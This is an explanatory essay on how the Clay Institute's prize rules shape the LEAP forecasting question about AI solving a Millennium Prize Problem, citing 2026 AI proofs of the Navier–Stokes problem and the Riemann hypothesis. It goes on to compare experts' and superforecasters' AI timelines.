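
AI's recent results in mathematics show that an achievement can come long before it counts towards a forecasting question. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median forecast was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

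The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The agents found that the equations can "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a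 conjecture from 1859 that is closely connected to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper, Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. One day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Two other tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one.

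So AI had the capability by November 2026 at the latest. LEAP's question still doesn't have an answer, because it depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute. Under the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022), a solution can win only if:

- a suitable journal or other "qualifying outlet" has published it;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

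The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), responded to Alpöge's announcement on 4 December, but the two-year rule prevents it from awarding the prize before late 2028, and the wait could easily be longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It is still a draft and relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove outright.

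The question will resolve as yes for 2030 only if a qualifying outlet publishes one of the solutions by the end of 2028 and mathematicians accept it promptly. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to the institute's decision. At that pace, a proof published in December 2026 would win the prize in December 2033, and LEAP would record that AI hadn't solved a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030.

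The second condition is that five mathematicians who specialise in the problem agree that AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Both proofs seem likely to meet this condition, but the panelists had to forecast that judgment too.

It is therefore hard to tell from a 20% forecast how good a panelist expected AI to be at mathematics. One panelist might have thought there was a 25% chance that AI would find a proof in time and an 80% chance that the institute would then recognise it by the deadline. Another might have put these chances at 80% and 25%. Both would have answered 20%, although the second was far more optimistic about AI.

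Superforecaster Dan Mayland, who explained his answers in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, had read the rules. He gave 2027 a 2% chance because someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He gave 2030 a 40% chance and 2040 80%. He was optimistic mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland suspected that the two-year rule had lowered other panelists' forecasts.

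Superforecasters are trained to look for rules like this, so they may give later dates than experts who think mainly about the technology. An outsider could mistake those later dates for doubt about AI or an expectation of heavy regulation. The rule evidently made little difference between the two groups here, since their medians were almost identical. But LEAP's AGI date also has conditions attached, so it could come later than the underlying capability.

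### What a few years of results can say about 2046 and 2060

The short-range results are good evidence that superforecasters underestimated technical progress between 2022 and 2026, and that AI specialists underestimated it less. They are much weaker evidence about whose date for advanced AI is better, because a forecaster who was wrong about how quickly models would master exams could still be right that the remaining problems will take decades. The tournament's own results do little to settle this, since the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their forecasts of long-range risks were all close to zero.

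Long-range forecasts also change a lot between surveys. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 median was therefore 2060, the same year the tournament's superforecasters gave for a less demanding milestone. The 13-year shift is almost as large as the gap between superforecasters and experts.

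Some generalists have recently shortened their timelines too. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). Measured from late 2026, the wait fell from about five years to about two. Faster technical progress is the obvious explanation, but a forecaster who had expected governments to intervene and then saw Congress pass nothing would also have had reason to choose an earlier date.

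The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The specialists put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the specialists' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which would hardly help to decide between them.
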